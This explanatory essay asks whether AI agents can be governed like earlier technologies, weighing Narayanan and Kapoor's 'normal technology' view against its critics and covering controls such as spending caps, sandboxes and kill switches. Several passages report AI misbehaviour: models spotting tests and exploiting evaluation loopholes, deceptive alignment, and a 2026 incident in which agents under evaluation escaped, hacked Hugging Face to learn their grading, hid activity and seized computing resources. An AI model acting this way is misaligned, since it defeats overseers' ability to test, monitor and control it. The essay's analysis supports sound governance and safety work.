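# The case that AI agents can be governed like earlier technologies

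## What AI agents are and why they are said to break the pattern of earlier technologies

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment account. Businesses use agents to write software and answer customers, and private users let them fill in forms and shop. Their spread has started an argument about whether existing controls on powerful or dangerous technologies, such as aircraft certification, product recalls and driving licences, will work for software that chooses its own actions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think they will. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policy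 or technical breakthroughs. Their critics reply that the comparison with tools fails for agents.

### How an agent works

No standard definition of an agent exists. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces inconsistent use of the word from the 1970s to today's leading companies. In defining agents, OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is more useful for distinguishing them from similar systems. Under this scheme, a chatbot has no tools or lasting memory, and traditional automation has no AI model. An agent has all three, makes plans, and can act without a person approving each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 widely used products, sets a practical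 threshold: the system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose which tools to use, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

A consultant might ask a travel-booking agent to get her to a conference in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday and home by Thursday night, for under 600 euros. The software around the language model combines her request with standing instructions and a list of available tools: a flight search, her calendar, a hotel site and a stored payment card. The model writes a plan, then a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Its first call is for flights to Lisbon on Monday evening or Tuesday morning. The model cannot run the search itself, so ordinary software reads the call, runs the search and returns the result to the model as text. The model's next call goes to the calendar, which shows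 a meeting on Monday until six. That rules out the cheapest flight, so the model changes the plan. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another call, or until a control interrupts it, for example to get the consultant's approval for the payment.

The consultant supplied the goal, and the model produced the sequence of steps, which nobody had written in advance. The model also produced the tradeoff between a cheap fare and a late arrival. Words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand here. Staufer and colleagues use them for computational processes and say they don't mean to imply humanlike intention or consciousness, neither of which the loop above requires.

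An agent like this has a developer, which builds the model, and a deployer, which puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, meaning the accounts, data and tools it can use and how much it can spend. One firm may do both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, or the jobs may be split, as when a travel company builds its booking service on a model it rents from another firm.

An agent's permissions are distinct from its autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), what an agent can access and change depends on its tools and their permissions, while its autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person has to approve a step. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, makes the same distinction. A booking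 agent that can only read the calendar cannot cancel a meeting, however autonomous it is. An agent that can also edit the calendar and use a company card can do real damage even with little autonomy, because the person approving its steps may approve a harmful one without checking it carefully.

### Three things "agency" can mean

Much of the argument about AI agents comes from people using "agency" in different senses. It may mean that a system chooses how to reach a goal somebody else set, that it runs without supervision, or that it has aims nobody gave it.

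Computer scientists have been mixing two ideas of an agent for decades, one that pursues goals set by its designers and one that pursues its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven influential definitions. Wooldridge's, from 1999, describes agents as acting to meet "their design objectives", while Franklin and Graesser's, from 1997, describes an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". More recently, *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) includes "formulating goals" among the abilities of agentic systems in general, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the unbounded generation of goals for the top of their scale of goal complexity.

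The booking agent is built to choose its own means, but the people who configure it decide whether it also runs unsupervised. Staufer and colleagues found that the ordinary chat modes of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt, while Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, runs a task to the end and gives the user little chance to step in. The level of autonomy can differ widely even within a single product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker outside direction, and they regard full autonomy as undesirable unless the system's reach and abilities are tightly limited and its alignment is robust. Alignment is the degree to which a system's own aims match what its developers and users intend, as distinct from limits imposed on it from outside.

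An agent's ability to book a flight doesn't imply that it has aims nobody gave it. The distinction is less clear when the goal is vague. An agent told to "make money" has to decide for itself most of what that involves, and an observer may struggle to tell whether an odd action is a means to that goal or reflects an aim of the agent's own.

Both sides of the governance dispute accept that agents choose the means to their goals and that people can leave them unsupervised. They disagree mainly about whether outside limits and legal duties still work when neither the maker nor the user can foresee which means an agent will choose. This problem can arise even if the agent has no aims of its own, because a harmful step can be the shortest route to a harmless goal. For example, a booking agent told to secure a seat on a crowded route might hold a dozen reservations under invented names. If agents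 had their own aims, the problem would be considerably worse, because they might consistently work against their limits, and preventing harm would then depend much more on alignment.

### Precedents and the ordinary kinds of governance

A technology precedent is an earlier technology whose history serves as a guide to handling a new one. People use precedents to make predictions, such as that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, or to borrow the rules that governed the earlier technology. A borrowed rule works only to the extent that the new technology shares the features that made the rule effective, and most disputes about agents concern which features those were.

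Several kinds of existing rules are available. Certification requires an approved body to examine a design before anyone may use it. Incident investigators reconstruct how an accident happened and recommend changes. Product duties require a manufacturer to design for foreseeable use, warn buyers, and recall defective products. Liability makes a responsible party pay for harm after it happens. Registration ties a thing to a named keeper, as a number plate does. Licensing tests the operator and lets an authority withdraw permission later. Insurance spreads the cost of accidents and gives the insurer a reason to price risk. Company law is also relevant because it deals with organisations that act in their own name and that no single person fully directs.

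Some of these rules already apply to software that acts by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt the market when prices move too far.

### The objection that agents are not tools

A hammer does nothing until someone uses it, so the law can hold responsible the person who used it or the firm that made it badly. Older kinds of governance mostly start from the user or the maker. An AI agent selects actions that its maker did not design and its user did not request, so both can truthfully say they did not expect what it did.

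Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, examine this problem in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and borrows its method of checking them from EU product safety rules. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before agents were in wide use. They read it as assuming that an AI system has clear bounds when it goes into service, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility among distinct human roles. They consider these assumptions workable for much conventional AI but brittle for agents. The assumptions rest on an older one, that AI affects the world only through the people who use it. Staufer and colleagues contrast agents with chatbots, which often do harm when somebody acts on their output, for example by running malicious code a chatbot has written to break into a website. An agent can break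 into the website directly, without involving a person who might have hesitated.

Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the point with a small vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run in its office in 2025. Claude was told to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what people liked. It also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. At one point Claude proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. The sums were trivial, but the problems were spread across a month of decisions that nobody had asked for, some sensible and some bizarre, so an inspector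 could not have found a single faulty output.

Testing before release may not close the gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after deployment. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on certification. The agent incidents of 2026 have also spread the objection well beyond law journals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links those incidents to immature safety practices and to trade-offs between capability and security.

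The objection overstates how passive earlier technology was. Autopilots and trading programs act without a person directing each step, and IMDA observes that software agents are not a new idea and that most of their risks are familiar. Language-model agents differ in the range of things they can do. Engineers can write down the rule an autopilot follows and the conditions in which it holds, whereas a language-model agent can attempt anything its tools allow. An agent with a web browser can attempt nearly everything a person could do with one.

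A deployer who cannot predict what an agent will do next may also still know what it cannot do, a distinction often missing from the objection. Nobody predicted the metal cubes, but the machine could lose no more than the stock and money Anthropic had given it. How reassuring this is depends on how tight the permissions are, whether they hold, and whether a series of individually permitted actions can add up to something nobody would have permitted.

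### What "governable" means

An agent is governable when someone identifiable is accountable for it, people can stop it, the harm it can cause is limited, and its failures lead to lasting corrections. An agent can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

It is easy to find someone responsible for the booking agent if a travel company sells it under its own name and refunds the consultant who lands in the wrong city. Responsibility is less clear with HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses assemble their own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe it as a case where HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. When such an agent does harm, the cause may lie in the model, the tools, the settings or some interaction among them. The law can still name a responsible party in advance, without waiting for anyone to identify the cause.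 In a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan argued that even in software engineering, where AI now writes most of the code, a human still has to be accountable for the final product.

Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents that run autonomously, and some business platforms can only stop every agent at once. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the products, so an undocumented switch may exist. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, stress that the value of a stop button depends on what happens to actions already under way. If the booking agent is stopped after buying the flight but before reserving the hotel, the consultant is left with a flight and nowhere to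 stay.

A bound on harm is a limit, set beforehand, on how bad the outcome can be. Examples are a cap on the payment card and a rule that the agent may buy only refundable fares. Deployers can put agents that run code in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching outside systems. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for nine of the 30 agents.

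Perhaps the hardest thing to show is that a correction will hold outside the place where it was made, as the vending machine illustrates. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic tried again later in 2025 with newer models, stronger supervision and another agent acting as chief executive, and the shop in its own offices did much better. But when the same system went to the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Firms also need to learn from each other's failures, and Gardhouse and colleagues identify a gap in European law on this point. The provider of an AI system must investigate after a serious incident, but the AI Act does not specifically require it to report what it found.

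A technology can be well governed and still be dangerous. Cars kill people in every country that has them, yet they are among the most thoroughly governed machines in existence. Each has a registered keeper and usually an insurer, police can take it off the road, and a defect that turns up in enough crashes leads to a recall. An agent, by contrast, might run for years without hurting anyone while nobody could say who owned it or how to switch it off. So neither one bad accident nor a clean record settles whether ordinary governance can work for agents. The comparison with cars is limited, though, because traffic law relies on a crash harming only the people on one stretch of road. If one agent's failure could spread through thousands of accounts in an afternoon, or could end in loss of control, where a system acts outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, then compensation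 and recalls would come too late to count as governing it.

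## The normal technology argument for human control of agents

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, and some readers took the title to mean that AI is nothing special. The authors count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be at least as disruptive. What they reject is the picture of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they state a worldview and do not try to answer every objection, so the argument about control is scattered across several parts of the text. It comes to four premises and a conclusion:

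1. AI does good and harm mainly when people deploy it, not when they develop it.
2. People and institutions choose whether to deploy a system, for what purpose and with what permissions.
3. Operators can control a system in many ways that fall between sealing it off and approving its every step.
4. Where errors are costly, safety concerns slow adoption, which leaves time to work out controls and rules.
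5. Therefore control stays mainly with people and organisations, even as AI becomes far more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The premises about deployment are mostly descriptive. The premise about forms of control is partly descriptive, because many of the methods already exist, and partly predictive, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect new methods to appear as AI advances. They also observe that adoption has been slow in the past and expect it to remain so. The conclusion is both a forecast that people will keep control and advice that they should. If a bank gave an agent unrestricted access to its customers' accounts, for example, people would have more reason to doubt the forecast and to follow the advice.

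### Control at the point of deployment

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. A model that can plan a journey does nothing for travellers until a company builds a booking service around it, connects the service to a payment system and persuades people to use it. At each step, somebody can refuse, wait or attach conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI systems are external, so a system could not escape them by improving its own design. A booking agent that became twice as good at planning would face the same spending cap on the payment card, because the bank enforces it.

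The idea that agency is a design choice is older than this essay. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed it in 2019 under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that AI could match and surpass human ability as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task, without any single system that pursues long-term goals of its own. Such services could even divide the work of improving AI. On this view, people might choose to build a general agent with open-ended aims, but advanced AI does not have to take that form. Drexler took superhuman ability seriously, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Companies have since built general-purpose agents, so the choice he described is now mostly about how much freedom and access to give them.

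Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument about safety in a March 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property", which appears in *At a glance*, a dated list of their essays. The 2025 essay illustrates the point with phishing, where a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A request for a persuasive email could serve marketing or fraud, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them. That information lies in the rest of the operation, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there, for example in email filters and browser warnings.

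For agents in ordinary use, Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate has focused too much on two extremes. Relying on alignment leaves safety decisions to the model while it runs. Having a person review every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer ends up approving actions without proper scrutiny or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. Options between these extremes include audits before and after release, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and techniques from computer security and safety engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, much as factory work moved from manual labour towards running machines. They expect firms to be tempted to cut people out and let agents do whole jobs. But they think poorly controlled AI will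 make too many mistakes to be good business, which gives firms an incentive to keep people in control, and that regulation can strengthen this incentive.

Good controls let a deployer keep an agent in check, but this part of the argument also assumes that the deployer will pay for them, switch them on and leave them on. The list of methods doesn't support that assumption.

### The evidence for slow adoption

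Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from their earlier paper *Against Predictive Optimization*, which compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will suffer maltreatment. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods are rare, and they found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models. They argue that safety is a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate how a complex and opaque model will behave in every setting where people might use it.

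"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This input predicts sepsis very well in old records, because the doctor had by then spotted the illness. It doesn't help on a ward, where the tool is supposed to alert doctors before they prescribe the antibiotics.

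The survey of 50 uses is decent evidence that old methods persist in high-stakes decisions, but weaker evidence of why they do. Agencies may keep simple formulas because they are cheap, because officials have to explain their decisions, or because newer methods are barely better at predicting how individual lives turn out. Narayanan and Kapoor call for more empirical work on the reasons for the lag. The sepsis tool fits poorly with the claim that adoption is slow, because hospitals did adopt it and its faults emerged in use. It better supports the argument that people should adopt such tools slowly where errors do serious harm than the claim that they already do.

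Self-driving cars fit the premise more closely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of play against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for the next version. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far they could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder form of the problem with agents. Booking the wrong flight is much less serious than a crash, but still serious enough that companies cannot let agents learn from their mistakes with real customers.

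Habits and ways of organising work slow adoption even where safety is not at stake. A study cited in the essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Similarly, factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came about 40 years later, after firms had redesigned their buildings and jobs around the production line. In a keynote to machine learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan distinguished the growth of capabilities from product development, early adoption and the slow adaptation of organisations. He said that this adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where coding agents have spread early.

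This is useful evidence about jobs and economic growth. It is less reassuring about control, because an agent with a company's passwords can do damage long before the company has reorganised around it.

### The objection from the fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, disputes the adoption premise. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a study the paper cites found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The paper also cites a survey in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Another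 example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly withdrew it, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this objection. They distinguish availability from use, and occasional use from heavy use, so they convert the 40% figure into working hours. The AI Futures writers answer that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session. They are right that brief use can have large consequences, but their surveys mostly count people who consult a chatbot, which is different from letting an agent make decisions.

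A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment, and the chatbot has no access to the hospital's systems. But the hospital did not choose the chatbot, cannot audit it and may not know that the doctor uses it. This is a problem for the normal technology argument because audits and monitoring generally need an institution to run them. If doctors began informally connecting agents to patient records, the hospital would lose control of the deployment without deciding to give it up.

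The objection is stronger for AI companies. AI Futures Project writers name AI laboratories, governments and armed forces as the adopters that matter most in their scenario. The laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using their latest models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. They reply that fast progress inside an AI company still has to pass through products and organisations before it changes society. Narayanan made a similar point in the AI as Normal Technology keynote, saying that no milestone reached in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

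The slow spread of AI through the economy answers a claim about employment better than a claim about danger. In *Do humans know when to stop?*, Nageswaran (2026) cites the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch's observation that the threshold for danger is well below the threshold for usefulness. A system that succeeds at hacking tasks half the time could cause large-scale harm, while one that replaces workers must be reliable almost all the time over a much wider range of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the main point in May 2026, when they wrote that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against misuse, and they look to other defences against it.

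### The dispute over "speculative" risk

An agent could also do great harm with no attacker behind it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and research might tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different because it largely reflects how unsettled the future is, and more observation would do little to resolve it.

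Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category because the case for it rests on assumptions that may turn out false. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that organisations would not give a system that much power until it had performed reliably in less important jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, not give it a more consequential task.

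A system that behaved well during its trials and badly once it had power would get past this filter. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment. The essay acknowledges that some deceptive behaviour has already appeared in leading models, but treats it as an engineering problem and predicts that better AI will improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself. Its argument from trials, however, assumes that behaviour in minor jobs is a fair guide to behaviour in major ones. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes that assumption less safe than it looked in 2025.

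AI Futures Project writers think the distinction is incoherent, because anyone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, as with the asteroid, and everyone else has to judge from incomplete evidence. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The writers concede that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but call this a difference of degree.

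AI Futures also argues that the distinction would be a bad guide to policy even if it were coherent. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. The other trusted the general rule that the world seldom changes quickly, and thought the worst outcomes unlikely without being able to say exactly why. AI Futures argues that people who dismissed the danger because the forecast still rested on assumptions mistook uncertainty for safety.

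The objection about coherence seems right that there is no sharp line, since nuclear war and AI catastrophe both depend on some facts we could discover and some we can't. The coronavirus comparison applies less well to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they do not recommend ignoring speculative risks. They reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of catastrophe, because AI has neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model from which to estimate that probability. They recommend measures that would help whether or not the danger is real, including research on risks, early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

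The "normal technology" label does affect policy on open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor favour these models because they spread defensive tools widely and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They admit that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Writers at the AI Futures Project expect AI to begin improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, so they have much more reason to worry that governments would change course too late.

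### Resilience and extraordinary intervention

Given this uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience requires preparing before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't require predicting exactly what will. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few actors through measures such as licensing developers or banning open models.

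They developed the contrast in "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal because it gains capabilities that even its developers did not foresee. He concludes that governments may need extraordinary powers to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

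Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts activity because of harm people anticipate and have not yet seen.
- It restricts the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on the developer and its honest users as well as on criminals.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

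An intervention can be extraordinary without having all of these features, but the more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this measure, the paper ranks voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and calls American export controls on AI chips modest. A licensing regime with continuing power over which models anyone may release would be much more extraordinary.

Their case against going that far is partly practical. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and the authors estimate that open models trail the most capable closed ones by months. If restrictions delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, they argue, governments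 should use that time to strengthen defences.

They also appeal to history. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. When malicious programs called worms began to spread through the early internet, society kept the internet open and responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. They acknowledge that, for a time, fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and want public investment in defending them now.

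The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 acknowledges that the weak point in this programme is political. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and businesses to act together over years, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the American federal government is bad at this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and transparency rules. Their argument that ordinary governance can cope with AI therefore depends on that governance improving considerably.

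Autonomous agents also complicate the idea that a restriction is extraordinary when it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm. A developer is a third party when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, but not when agents it runs itself break into another company's computers. Restricting the developer after such a break-in would be neither purely precautionary nor a burden on a third party, so it would be much less extraordinary by the paper's measure.

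### The changes of 2026

In the AI as Normal Technology keynote of July 2026, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI, producing better systems that improve it further. He said he takes the possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it.

The condition makes the claim narrower than it had been ten months earlier. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their reasoning about deployment would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because so many limits lie outside the systems. The two statements are compatible if self-improvement turns out to be gradual, which the original essay described as more likely than a single decisive moment. AI Futures Project writers also expect a continuous process, though a very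 steep one. Their concern is whether institutions could adapt at that speed, since even gradual change can be too fast for a legislature. They accept that outside controls are valuable early on, when AI is close to human level, but doubt that the controls will last beyond that stage.

An incident in July also tested this view without any such discontinuity. Hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that known controls would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had not used them. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also warn that controlling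 agents is not a solved problem and will stay feasible only if companies invest enough in it to keep up with rising capability. They would put more of any additional funding into control than into alignment.

They also list some mistakes of their own, two of which affect the argument for human control. They say they paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation, as distinct from widespread deployment. This weakens the premise that harm comes mainly from deployment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Counting any use of an agent with real tools as deployment would save the premise, but such cases lack the long chain of products and customers that was supposed to provide time and points of control. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. The argument needs that assumption to get from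 the existence of controls to the conclusion that people will keep control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents support another part of their view, the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, so society had a warning and reacted strongly. This is a fair reading of the known cases, but they don't show how many incidents went unnoticed. The Indian Express, in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, reports that some of the agents explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted in the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, sees the events as evidence that serious loss of control is already happening, because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own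 computing infrastructure.

The September essay says it remains an open question whether the public reaction will meaningfully change how AI companies behave. It accepts the answer as a test of how useful the AI as Normal Technology framework is, which gives readers a fairly concrete way to judge it.

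## How deployment choices limit what an agent can do

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends heavily on settings a deployer chooses before an agent starts work. These settings vary greatly in strength, from a payment cap that a bank enforces to an approval request that someone may grant without reading.

### An invoice agent with a known maximum loss

Suppose a company sets up an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. It can pay only suppliers on a list kept by the finance department, and it can make at most ten payments a day of up to 500 euros each, so the company can directly lose at most 5,000 euros a day. That limit holds if the agent misreads an invoice, if a fraudster deceives it, or even if it has aims of its own, because the limit doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

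The cap on daily losses depends on the bank enforcing the limits, on the agent being unable to edit the supplier list, and on one daily count covering every copy of the agent. Four copies with separate counts could lose 20,000 euros a day. Losses grow until somebody notices, so an error that goes unseen for 15 working days could cost 75,000 euros with a single copy. The cap does not cover indirect losses, such as late fees on bills the agent failed to pay.

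Suppose the company adds a web browser to look up missing invoices and a code runner to tidy spreadsheets. The bank still enforces the cap on payments, but the agent can now fill in forms on any website and run any program it can write, so nobody can list everything it might do. It might order goods on credit, accept the terms of a contract or send confidential files to the wrong firm. Any of these could cost more than 5,000 euros, so the cap no longer limits the total loss. The company could limit the loss again if it restricted the browser to reading a few approved sites and ran the code with no network connection or access to accounts. It would have to work out similar restrictions for every tool it added later.

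The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

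### What each limit stops

The supplier list is an example of least privilege, the security rule that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, but the rule depends on the deployer working out in advance what the task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An administrator normally sets permissions, and the agent must not be able to change them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs. Agents there can freely edit files in a user's project folders, but they need the user's consent to write anywhere else in the home directory, because a change to an agent's own configuration could alter its permissions.

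Spending and rate caps limit the harm that can build up from actions the agent is allowed to take. A rate cap, such as ten payments a day, also gives people time to notice a problem. Caps work best when harm grows with the quantity they count. This is true of payments but not of deleted files, since losing one customer database may be worse than losing a thousand drafts. A cap is safest when someone outside the deployment, such as the bank, enforces it. If the company stores the cap in the agent's own settings, it is only as secure as those settings.

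Sandboxes confine the effects of code, and network limits restrict which outside systems an agent can contact. With both in place, the invoice agent could run a faulty program without damaging the company's other machines. This protection depends on the sandbox having no gaps and every permitted connection being safe. Whoever administers the computer can change both controls, and often has a reason to. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of work on its coding agent, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Feng and colleagues found that many agent products show users that a sandbox exists, but not whether it is working properly, for example whether anything has leaked out of it.

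Requiring human approval lets a person stop a particular action before it takes effect. This works only if the reviewer understands the request, has time to consider it and is willing to refuse. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues favour letting users set such rules too, but warn that an agent might subtly steer people towards approving.

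Logging and monitoring help people discover errors sooner, which for the invoice agent could save up to 5,000 euros a day, but they don't stop errors on their own. They work only if the record is complete and somebody looks at it. The agencies caution that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that long, repetitive logs make useful signals hard to find. They recommend that agents have no write access to their logs and that a person review any request to delete a log.

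An automatic cut-off can act before anyone has read the log. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow two kinds from safety engineering: circuit breakers, like those on stock markets, and fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. The company might freeze payments if three went to the same supplier within an hour. A cut-off works only if someone has chosen a measurement that will reveal the harm, and if stopping the agent is safe. Stopping the invoice agent delays some bills, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without them. The operator sets the threshold and should be the only one who can restart the agent.

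The company can also revoke the agent's credentials, the digital keys it presents to use the bank and other services. If each agent has its own credentials, whoever runs the company's identity system can revoke them without disrupting other software. Credentials that expire when a job ends limit the damage even if nobody revokes them. Revocation cannot undo a payment, though, and it depends on every service checking the credential each time it is used. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up, which lets an attacker reach account functions that should need a fresh check.

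### How well people review an agent's requests

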